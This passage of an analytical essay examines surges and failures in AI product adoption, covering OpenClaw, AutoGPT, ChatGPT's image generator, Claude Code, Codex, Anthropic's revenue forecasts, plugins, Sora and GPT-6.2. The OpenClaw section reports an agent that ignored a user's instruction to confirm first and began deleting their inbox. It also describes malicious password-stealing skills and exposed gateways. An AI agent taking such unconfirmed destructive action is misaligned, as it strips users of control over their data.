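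Publicity explains the timing of the surge better than OpenClaw's basic design, which had been public for two months by then. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened the same week, drew more attention to the project. Moltbook had over 770,000 registered agents within about a week, but *Governance by Design* (2026) reports that only about 90,700 were active over a three-week period.

On 15 February, OpenAI announced that it had hired Steinberger. Sam Altman wrote that OpenClaw would remain open source under a foundation, with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger said he now wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use" (Tsai, 2026, *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI*), so he evidently did not think OpenClaw was that agent yet.

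### Installation queues in China

In early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen so that its engineers could install OpenClaw on their laptops. They included students, retirees and office workers, according to Fortune (2026). Others paid for help. Remote installation was priced at 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) and home visits at around 500 yuan, according to *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng, 2026).

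So people were paying to install a free program. This is good evidence that the program was hard to install and that people wanted it, but not that users were satisfied. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who hoped his agent would organise his specialist knowledge better than a chatbot could. Many people in the queues must also have been paying for what they hoped the product would do, since they had not yet used it.

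Chinese companies then made OpenClaw much easier to use by building their own wrappers around it. Alibaba released a phone app for people who could not code, and Tencent let users control OpenClaw from WeChat. Caixin Global (2026) reports that these versions often ran in the cloud, which kept the agent away from files on the user's computer. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities offered subsidies of 2 to 10 million yuan to attract start-ups, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

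The national government was more cautious, and in March it restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and state-owned companies. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* attributes regulators' action to a backlash from people who called themselves "lobster victims".

Chinese companies and subsidies probably explain only part of OpenClaw's growth in China. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports that in one month, traffic to OpenClaw's website grew about 15-fold from China, about 14-fold from Canada and about 11-fold from Germany.

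### Stars, installations and model traffic

OpenClaw had more than 250,000 GitHub stars by early March and 360,000 in April. People can star a project with one click, without installing anything, so stars measure attention. *ASTELD* contrasts the stars with OpenClaw's commercial use. None of the 500 largest American companies was a customer, and the 180 or so start-ups built around OpenClaw earned a combined $320,000 or so a month, an average of less than $1,800 each.

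Estimates of active use are rough. *Governance by Design* gives more than two million monthly users in March, based on GitHub traffic and package downloads. OpenClaw was releasing a new version about every two days, so download counts could include the same person many times. For April, *ASTELD* gives more than three million monthly users but only about 500,000 running copies, or about six users per copy, which is hard to believe for a personal assistant.

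The figure for running copies is doubtful too. *ASTELD* gives almost the same number for copies reachable from the internet, so the count of running copies may have left out every copy that was properly closed off.

Model traffic comes closer to measuring use. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that each participating app processes. Its *App & Agent Rankings* listed OpenClaw first in March 2026, while its *OpenClaw* page listed the app ninth in December. The totals below appear to cover about a month each.

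| Date in 2026 | Tokens processed | Rank among apps |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 13.7 trillion | 1 |
| 23 May | 6.95 trillion | 2 |
| 15 November | 13.6 trillion | 9 |
| 4 December | 10.5 trillion | 9 |

Traffic had halved by OpenRouter's May count, then returned to its March level by November. OpenClaw still fell to ninth place, so other apps must have grown much faster. Traffic fell again between November and December, entirely because of one model, Step 5 Preview, made by the Chinese company StepFun. Its traffic fell from 6.29 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's November count to 3.03 trillion in the December one, while traffic to all other models went from about 7.3 trillion to 7.5 trillion.

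These figures have two large gaps. OpenRouter handles only 1% to 2% of the world's language-model traffic, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), and its figures exclude everyone who connects OpenClaw directly to a model company or runs a model at home. Tokens also measure how much work agents do, not how interested people are. An agent that checks its list every half hour does so 48 times a day, even if its owner has forgotten about it.

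Other signs suggest that enthusiasm cooled after the spring. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills. Its listings nearly doubled between 20 March and 22 June, from 33,399 to 65,175, but grew by less than 5% over the next three weeks. In August, 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) described OpenClaw, the "lobster" of the title, as nearly cold.

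That article covered OpenClaw 2.0, which the project released on 30 August after almost seven weeks without an update. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) says the team had set out to simplify installation. The new installer looks for the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and leaves most other settings for later. Easier installation may have helped traffic recover by November, but a cheap or popular new model could have had the same effect.

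### AutoGPT in April 2023

Before OpenClaw, an agent called AutoGPT attracted a crowd of programmers on GitHub in April 2023. The open-source program let a user state a goal in ordinary language and used a model to plan and carry out the steps. O'Reilly compares its early rise with OpenClaw's. But AutoGPT's agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and people soon gave up on them.

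Small errors matter more to an agent than to a chatbot, because each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 82%. An agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes will do better. A modest gain on a test of single steps can therefore make an unusable agent useful.

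The public's interest in AutoGPT was not latent demand as defined here, because the capability people wanted did not yet exist and no interface could have supplied it. By late 2025 models could plan several steps, use tools in sequence and recover from errors, and O'Reilly credits much of OpenClaw's success to that timing. The earlier toolkits could connect to capable models but never reached the general public. These cases suggest that packaging can lead to mass adoption only once a model is good enough for the task. BlenderBot similarly had a free chat window but lacked a model suited to everyday work.

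The comparison is not a controlled test, because the interface differed as well as the model. AutoGPT did not run in people's messaging apps. O'Reilly also gives no figures for how many people stopped using it, and nobody knows how it would have fared with the models of 2026. Still, its reported failures came from the model, and putting it in WhatsApp would not have fixed them.

### Exposed computers and malicious skills

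To be useful, OpenClaw needs broad access, including to passwords, email and files. Early versions left the Gateway open to the internet by default, without any login. O'Reilly reports that researchers found 135,000 exposed copies, of which more than 15,000 had flaws that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. *ASTELD* gives about 500,000 exposed copies in late March but the same 15,000 with serious flaws. The share at serious risk was therefore 11% or 3%, though the 3% figure may combine scans from different dates.

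Researchers also found more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, some of which stole passwords. The share of skills that were malicious is less certain, because counts of the total differ. *Governance by Design* counts about 10,700 skills published by March, which would make 800 about 7% of the total, but Xiong and Zhang's count for that month would make it about 2%.

Automated scanners disagree too much to establish which skills are malicious. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them on 61,990 skills listed in June. At least one scanner flagged 39% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. Most flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, labeled 210 malicious.

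Two human reviewers then examined a sample of 180 skills. They judged that about a quarter of those that no scanner had flagged needed a closer look, which is a much lower standard than judging them malicious. The reviewers drew their sample from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly, so the result may not hold for the whole registry. The number of victims is even harder to estimate, because the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 47% of downloads.

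### Who could have forecast the surge?

Steinberger is not known to have forecast OpenClaw's adoption. In late January he wrote that the project had "grown far beyond what I could maintain alone", which is consistent with surprise, but he wrote it after the surge had begun. Users ran OpenClaw on their own machines and paid for their own models, so he didn't reserve servers, which might have shown how much use he expected.

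The companies that made the models were in a worse position to predict OpenClaw's sudden adoption. Anthropic had noticed the project by January, since its lawyers objected to the name, but it had not chosen the release date or decided to put an agent in WhatsApp. Users decided what the agent could access, and they did not always keep control of it. In February, Willison quoted a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then had to run to a computer to stop it from deleting their inbox.

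After AutoGPT, a model developer could reasonably have expected someone to eventually build a popular agent. Predicting this surge would have required guessing which of many hobby projects would catch on, in which month, and how much access users would give it. Even during the surge, no model company could see all of it. OpenClaw's users on OpenRouter had tried 504 models by December 2026, and none of the ten they used most that month came from Anthropic.

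## Surges in which the model also improved: ChatGPT images and Claude Code

Packaging is enough to explain the surges of OpenClaw, which ran on other companies' models, and Grok, which had been editing pictures for months before its surge. It is harder to explain the surges of ChatGPT's March 2025 image generator and Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, by packaging alone, because both followed a better model.

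### A new model behind the same chat window

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3, which had been the image generator in ChatGPT since October 2023. Free users had been able to make two pictures a day with DALL-E 3 since August 2024. People still asked for pictures in the same window, and the new generator was no cheaper. Unlike ChatGPT's launch, which had put a nearly unchanged model in new packaging, this release mainly changed the model.

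Previously, ChatGPT turned the user's request into a written description and passed it to a separate model, DALL-E 3, which started from random noise and removed it step by step until the picture matched the description. In the new release, GPT-4o, which already wrote ChatGPT's answers, also made the pictures, producing them piece by piece much as it produced text. OpenAI said GPT-4o could put legible writing into a picture and handle 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Users could also correct a picture over several messages.

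The most important change for the surge was that GPT-4o could work directly from a photograph. DALL-E 3 worked from a text description of the photograph, so a snapshot of two children on a beach became a picture of two different children. GPT-4o kept the poses, the clothes and some of the likeness in the faces. Within a day, people were posting family photographs and famous memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Altman made one his profile picture. OpenAI blocked requests to imitate individual living artists but allowed the styles of studios, which made this trend possible.

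Each picture showed other people what to ask for, as Grok's public replies later did. The request was easy to copy because it needed only a photograph and the name of a style.

A skilled user could already have made such pictures with Stable Diffusion, a free image model, and some extra software. In late 2022 the phone app Lensa sold stylised portraits made with that model and topped the App Store for a while, so some of the demand existed before GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave ChatGPT a new capability, but it was partly an easier way to make pictures that other tools could already produce.

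### Sign-ups, rate limits and the delayed free version

OpenAI had announced that the generator would be available to free and paying users from launch day. A day later, Altman wrote on X that it was far more popular than the company had expected, even though "we had pretty high expectations", and he postponed the free version. On 27 March he wrote that "our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models, and announced temporary rate limits. Free users got access about a week after the launch.

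This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI underestimated demand. The company published its plan for free access before it knew the outcome, so it evidently thought it had enough chips for everybody. Yet paying subscribers alone, probably fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's users, overloaded its chips. The plan included no figures for users or pictures, so the size of the error is unknown.

On 31 March, Altman wrote that ChatGPT had added a million users in the past hour, and that in 2022 this had taken five days. The comparison exaggerates the surge, because ChatGPT now had an app, a well-known name and a huge existing audience. OpenAI had reported 400 million weekly users in February and 500 million at the end of March, a net gain of roughly 100,000 an hour. The hour Altman described was therefore about ten times the average, and he did not say how long that pace lasted.

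The total number of weekly users shows no such jump. It grew by about 17 million a week between those two reports, then by about 11 million a week until it reached 800 million in October. The surge is easier to see in the number of images people made. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week or so, about five each. Most of those people must already have been using ChatGPT.

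DALL-E 3 had been available in the same place in ChatGPT for 17 months without causing a comparable rush, so placement alone cannot explain the surge. A better model was not enough either. On 12 March, Google had opened an image generator of the same general type, part of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, on a test site for developers, where it drew attention from enthusiasts but no mass audience. The comparison is imperfect because Google's pictures were not as good, but few members of the public would have found the generator even if they had been. The new model gave people a reason to make pictures, and ChatGPT's existing audience let the fashion spread in days.

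### Claude Code before and after Opus 4.5

Claude Code reads a programmer's files, plans a series of changes, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. Several changes to the model, the price and the product came close together:

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Preview of Claude Code | Tool |
| May 2025 | General release | Tool |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases its model Opus 4.5 | Model and price |
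| 25–31 December 2025 | Doubled usage limits for individual subscribers | Price |
| January 2026 | Cowork, a version for non-programmers | Interface |

Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test. Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model released two months earlier, had solved 77.2%. The gain was small, but even a small gain can make an agent much more useful. The release also cut the price for developers to a third of the previous Opus model's.

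The doubled limits gave subscribers more use for the same fee in a week when many programmers were off work and had time to experiment. Growth continued for months after the offer ended, which the offer can explain only if it gave people a habit they kept.

Anthropic released Cowork after the excitement about Claude Code had begun. In *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026), Boris Cherny said that his team built Cowork in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code, after users had pointed out that Claude Code was good for more than programming. He said it was "just kind of obvious that Cowork is the next step". Anthropic was responding to visible demand from people who were already using Claude Code for tasks such as their taxes. The same article reports that daily visitors to Claude from desktop computers had risen only 12% worldwide in the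 first weeks of January, according to outside data firms. That figure leaves out much of Claude Code's use, which was usually outside the browser.

Claude Code was also growing fast before Opus 4.5. In early September 2025, Anthropic said the tool's annualized revenue was more than $500 million. It passed $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital, an investors' website. Before the new model, revenue had taken two to three months to double, and at that pace it would have reached between $2 billion and $2.8 billion in February. By this measure, Claude Code stayed roughly on its earlier trend, despite the attention it received over the winter.

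The number of users may have risen more sharply. VentureBeat reports that weekly users doubled between 1 January and February, and that business subscriptions quadrupled. There are no comparable figures for the autumn, so we can't tell whether the pace of growth had changed.

### Planning for tenfold growth and getting eightyfold

Anthropic's company-wide revenue shows the clearest departure from trend. At a developer conference in May 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and had seen 80-fold growth. The 80-fold figure is annualised, meaning it assumes that the pace of the first quarter of 2026 would continue for a full year.

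Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports the annualised figure correctly in the text, but the headline presents it as growth within three months. That would have taken annualised revenue from $9 billion to $720 billion. VentureBeat says in a chart caption that growth was eight times Anthropic's forecast, which would be true only if growth continued at the annualised rate for a full year.

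To find the growth in one quarter, take the fourth root of the annual figure:

- planned: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times
- actual: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times
- actual divided by planned: 8^(1/4) ≈ 1.7

At the end of the quarter, revenue and use were therefore about 1.7 times what the plan implied. Similarly, after AOL introduced its flat rate, hours online were 1.6 to 1.8 times the earlier trend. Niantic's error for Pokémon Go was far larger.

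VentureBeat puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, or run rate, at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Booked revenue, the amount earned during a period, was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, and figures from the research firm Sacra imply it was $2.04 billion the quarter before. The table treats each pair of figures as one quarter's growth.

| Measure | Growth in the quarter | Annualised |
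|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Amodei's statement | 3.0 times | 80 times |
| Run rate, end of 2025 to March | 2.1 times | 20 times |
| Run rate, end of 2025 to April | 3.3 times | 123 times |
| Booked revenue, fourth quarter to first | 2.3 times | 29 times |

Amodei's figure implies a run rate of about $27 billion at the end of March, between the $19 billion and $30 billion figures. But annualising magnifies small differences, so moving the closing date by a few weeks could change the result from 80-fold growth to 20-fold or 123-fold. Booked revenue gives a lower result because it effectively compares the middle of one quarter with the middle of the next, and growth sped up towards the end. OpenAI has argued that the $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because it includes money that goes to cloud companies. Excluding that money would change the growth rate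 only if the share of such sales had changed.

Anthropic had reason to plan for tenfold growth, since its run rate had risen from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, and then ninefold in 2025. The company had in effect extrapolated this trend, but growth in the first quarter of 2026 departed from it.

Tenfold growth was also the top of the range Anthropic planned for, which Amodei describes in a transcript excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, as "it only grows a little to it grows 10x". If the company's central expectation was lower than tenfold, its forecast for the quarter was off by a factor of more than 1.7. If it had expected no growth, the factor would have been 3.0, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

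### A shortage that was partly a choice

Anthropic did run short of computing power. Subscribers complained about stricter limits in the spring, and in May the company rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 chips, from Musk's SpaceX. It then doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for most paying customers. According to the company's share prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, capacity rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such capacity between July and September, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

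But Amodei had explained in February why he would not buy enough computing capacity for the fastest growth he thought possible. A data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve. He said the company could go bankrupt if growth then turned out to be fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or came a year late (Fortune, 2026). He also admitted that part of him wondered whether tenfold growth would continue. The shortage therefore reflects caution as well as a wrong forecast, so his statement about the plan is better evidence of what Anthropic expected than the capacity it had.

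Growth has since slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the rise in booked revenue at 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At the third-quarter rate, revenue would grow less than fivefold in a year, well below the tenfold growth in the plan. Third-quarter revenue was still 8.3 times that of the last quarter of 2025, whereas steady tenfold annual growth would have made it 5.6 times. To finish the year exactly ten times up, revenue would have to reach $20.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 20% more than in the third. The plan may prove nearly right for 2026 as a whole, although it badly underestimated growth in the spring.

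Revenue is also a poor measure of how many people use a product. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), so revenue can rise because existing customers give agents more work or because new customers join. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September, but many of those added were existing customers whose spending had passed that threshold. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spent about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over that year. If the retention figure covers all customers, roughly three quarters of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year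 earlier.

### OpenAI's Codex in the same months

Use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, also grew rapidly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academics, found that weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. At that pace, growth over a year would be about 48-fold, though this measures users, not revenue.

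Codex use grew fastest among people who were not software developers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of these users rose 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold in organisations, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). Both groups started small, and the method probably inflates the multiples further. The researchers classified users as developers or non-developers by their activity in the 30 days before 11 June, so anyone who tried Codex in August and gave up would be missing from the starting figure. This affects developers too, so the finding that non-developers grew faster is more reliable than the multiples themselves. A separate OpenAI count shows a similar pattern, with weekly users at corporate customers up 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering since February.

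Better packaging plausibly brought in many of these people. Codex began in April 2025 as a program that users controlled by typing commands. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI released a Mac app and opened Codex to free users, and the app passed a million downloads in its first week. LatestLY reports that the number of users initially grew by 60% a week. Growth over the five months averaged about 8% a week. But OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that week, so the app, the free access and the new model are all possible causes of the early jump. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Codex could connect to email, calendars and office messaging by June, which gave office workers more reasons to use it.

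Johnston and colleagues argue more directly that capability alone does not explain adoption, because people with access to the same model used it to very different extents. In the four weeks to 11 June, fewer than 1% of individual ChatGPT or Codex users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had no usage limits and many colleagues to learn from. Its lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January, but in April, while the company was running training sessions, Codex's share of their AI output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month.

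These groups also do different work, and people who join an AI company are unusually willing to try its products. The comparison is good evidence that the setting affects how many people adopt a tool, but weak evidence about why use accelerated in early 2026. The researchers' data on difficult tasks are more informative about that. In December, 2.1% of sampled individual users gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these times, and users may just have become more willing to delegate long jobs. Still, people rarely keep giving a day's work to a tool that cannot do it, so better models probably contributed.

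### Dividing the credit between model, tool and timing

The new model was the main reason the surge in ChatGPT's images started. Where people generated images and what they paid had hardly changed, and the most popular use depended on something DALL-E 3 could not do. The surge was fast because ChatGPT already had an audience and the style was easy to copy.

The causes of Claude Code's growth are harder to separate. The tool reached $1 billion in annualized revenue before Opus 4.5 could have had much effect, so rapid growth did not require that model. Anthropic's growth accelerated most between February and April, after the holiday offer had ended and the company had released a newer model, Opus 4.6. Businesses may have spent the winter testing Claude Code and signed larger contracts in the spring, in which case the effects of Opus 4.5 would have appeared months after its November release.

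The timing suggests a cause common to several companies. Codex and OpenClaw also took off in early 2026, and corporate use of ChatGPT accelerated among both old and new customers. Anthropic's holiday limits and Cowork cannot explain growth at OpenAI. Models from several companies had probably become reliable enough for long tasks at around the same time, though publicity about agents could also have spread from one product to the next.

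The slowdown in the summer of 2026 is further evidence that the model matters. Claude Code and Cowork were still on sale, but growth fell by two thirds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a "rough patch" in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', including three Opus versions that users disliked, and also mentions claims that usage drops in summer. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation. Price cuts and discounts also reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million, too little to explain most of the slowdown.

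Anthropic could separate these causes better than any outsider. Its daily user numbers from October to April would show whether growth changed after the new model, the holiday offer or Cowork. Customers also used Opus 4.5 through other companies' programming tools, such as Cursor. If its use rose as much there as in Claude Code, the model would be the more likely cause, while a rise only in Claude Code would point to the tool. If a high share of the subscribers who first became active in the last week of December were still active in March, that would suggest that a week of cheaper use had a lasting effect. For images, OpenAI could count how many pictures in the first week began with an uploaded photograph, the one request that DALL-E 3 could not have met.

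## Launches that were expected to spread and did not

OpenAI underestimated demand for ChatGPT in 2022 and for its image generator in 2025, but some of its other products were used less than it hoped. Plugins and the GPT Store brought other developers' tools into ChatGPT, and neither became popular. The Sora video app topped the American App Store in autumn 2025, yet OpenAI announced its closure within six months. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2, which was stronger and cheaper than its predecessor, during a two-month period when OpenAI's revenue stopped growing.

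### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

In March 2023, OpenAI began letting other companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins. The travel sites Expedia and Kayak and the grocery service Instacart each built one. By November, developers had made thousands, according to Gizmodo. Plugins mainly gave people a new way to reach existing services, through a chat window that millions already used.

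OpenAI does not seem to have published a forecast of how many people would use plugins. Within about three months of the launch, Altman said that plugins lacked product-market fit, except for the one that browsed the web. A blog post reported his remarks, but the publisher later took it down at OpenAI's request. Companies rarely say this about a product they are still promoting, so the remark is good evidence that usage had disappointed OpenAI.

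In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, the software writer Rickard suggested that plugins had not caught on because GPT-4 picked the wrong plugin or failed at tasks with several steps, and because nobody had yet built a plugin that people felt they had to have. Rickard also thought that chat was the wrong interface, since people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and those who don't will find it hard to guide the model by typing.

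The last point helps to explain why an easy interface can fail. Its ease matters relative to the next easiest way of doing the same job. ChatGPT's chat window was far easier to use than an API, the main alternative in 2022, but not obviously easier than Kayak's own website. Willison, in a post also called *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, reported that he used ChatGPT's browsing and code-running modes every day but had not kept using any outside developer's plugin. Those two modes let ChatGPT do things it otherwise could not, while a shopping plugin gave users another way to reach a shop. Willison is only one user, but Altman made the same exception for browsing.

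OpenAI's next attempt was GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with their own instructions. It announced a store for them on 6 November 2023, and Heath (2023), in *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI*, saw natural parallels with the debut of the iPhone's App Store. On the same day, OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. Logan Kilpatrick, its head of developer relations, wrote that "most people will move over to GPTs" once the store opened. This recorded an expectation about people who already used or built plugins, not about how many new people GPTs would attract.

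Some of those developers were unhappy. One wrote in *Are plugins no longer available?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the plugin store had vanished on the day they were due to deliver a plugin to a client. DragApp's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* dates the GPT Store's opening to January 2024 and the end of plugins to 9 April that year.

OpenAI's GPT Store opened with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, but they were easy to make, so that number doesn't measure how many people used them. Siegler, a technology columnist, wrote about the store's spam problems and thought OpenAI was doing too much at once to make it work. An article that Siegler quotes likewise blames a lack of attention from the company's leaders, who were also working on a search engine, agents and Sora. The product itself probably contributed, because a GPT consisted largely of instructions that a user could often type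 into ordinary ChatGPT instead of searching a crowded store.

OpenAI is still pursuing the idea. DragApp, which sells such integrations, describes a progression from plugins to GPTs, then to "apps" and back to plugins. The demand may therefore have existed in 2023 while the models were too unreliable to meet it, as with AutoGPT that spring.

### The Sora app

OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024. In September 2025 it released an updated model with an iPhone app for making and sharing short videos. The app was free but required an invitation. PhoneArena reports more than a million downloads in a few days.

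*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI had hoped Sora would become another mass-market sensation after ChatGPT. Disney seems to have expected Sora to last, since in late 2025 it agreed to license characters to OpenAI and planned to invest up to $1 billion in the company.

Sora's daily users peaked at around a million shortly after the app's launch, then soon fell by more than half. Downloads peaked later, so a manager who watched only downloads would have noticed the problem late. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* gives about 3.3 million downloads for November and 1.1 million for February, figures that IBTimes UK attributes to the analytics firm Appfigures. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that downloads fell 32% between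 November and December, when most apps do well.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus when every leading AI developer was short of processing power. The app closed to users on 26 April, and the Disney partnership was effectively over.

Cost was a large part of the decision. Each clip took minutes to generate and required far more computing than text or a picture. Sora lost roughly $1 million a day, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. If losses were still that high when the app had fallen to 500,000 daily users, OpenAI was losing $2 a day on each one, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a Plus subscription. In-app purchases brought in only about $2.1 million in total, although most of Sora's revenue came through OpenAI's ordinary subscriptions.

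A product with several hundred thousand daily users might have survived if it were cheap to run, so the closure does not prove that hardly anyone wanted Sora. But daily use had halved months before the closure, most likely because the novelty wore off. People can enjoy making a few odd videos without having any reason to make more the next week. AP (2026) describes alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere over the app, and rivals' video models had overtaken Sora's by March, but neither explains such an early fall as well.

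Sora's release as a separate app may also have limited its adoption. ChatGPT's image generator, by contrast, reached more than 130 million people in about a week inside a product they already used. The Sora team proposed a new model that would make videos within ChatGPT, but OpenAI judged it too expensive to train.

### Trial and retention

The number of people who tried Sora did surge, but its *retention*, the share of users still using a product some time later, was low.

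Two products that attract the same number of users in their first month can end up very different in size if they retain users at different rates. In a simple model, a product gains *N* new users every month and keeps a share *r* of its existing users each month. The number of active users eventually settles at *N* / (1 − *r*), when arrivals equal departures. With a million new users a month, a product that keeps 50% of its users levels off at 2 million, while one that keeps 90% levels off at 10 million.

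The published figures for Sora give only a rough idea of its retention, because they do not follow the same people over time. From November to February the app had at least 7.8 million downloads. If daily use never recovered, it had fewer than one daily user for every 15 of those downloads. A much stronger sign of poor retention is that the number of daily users fell while millions of new people were still downloading the app. The low ratio alone is weaker evidence, since only about 10% of ChatGPT's early testers used it every day.

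### GPT-6.2

Plugins and Sora offered new ways to use AI, while GPT-6.2 was mainly a new model for existing products. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026 in a larger version, Astra, and a cheaper one, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as "a new standard for professional work".

GPT-6.2 did well on general tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra second of all models, five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and at a 20% lower price. Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. But on the same firm's index for coding agents, Astra's score stayed at 53 and Sol's fell three points to 49, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese technology article *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026).

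Early testers complained about using the model for real work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too early and wrote confusing summaries. 虎嗅网 describes a developer, Theo, who asked it for a new level of the game Outer Wilds. After about two hours, the model stopped to ask Theo which file one of its own internal processes had saved a video in. But testers praised its 3D work and its ability to spot problems that other models missed.

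Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed these improvements. He accepted that OpenAI still had work to do on ease of use.

In early December, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, which implies the company had expected about $62 billion. Before that, revenue had been growing quickly, with a quarter-on-quarter rise of nearly 50% reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

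Accounts of the Journal's report differ on how much of this to blame on GPT-6.2. Forlini writes that the model was at least partly responsible, while a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) says that it was mostly responsible. The stronger claim is hard to believe because GPT-6.2 was on general sale for only the last 14 of the 61 days in October and November. Revenue had evidently stopped growing well before most customers could try the model, so something else must have caused the plateau. It is still fair to blame GPT-6.2 in part for the lack of growth at the end of November, since a popular release might have restarted it.

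Competition is one possible explanation. Forlini mentions Anthropic's strength among business customers, who could choose its Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI's lower prices are another. Keverenge notes that the company had concentrated since September on offering strong models more cheaply. On one test of multi-step professional tasks, Astra cost less than a third as much per task as its predecessor. A customer who pays by usage would need to give it more than three times as many such tasks to spend the same amount. Use could therefore have grown while revenue did not, although OpenAI presumably allowed for its planned price cuts when it set its targets. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders attributed the plateau to customers not increasing their spending, which fits both explanations.

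OpenAI responded that it was in the "very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". It told Forlini that advertising was growing quickly and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended just as the plateau began, so the doubling does not contradict the report.

GPT-6.2 had little chance of setting off a rush among the general public because OpenAI offered it to subscribers and developers, and only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. The release shows that a higher score and a lower price are not enough to trigger sudden mass adoption, but three weeks is too short a time to judge how widely businesses will adopt it.

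### Altman on slow habits

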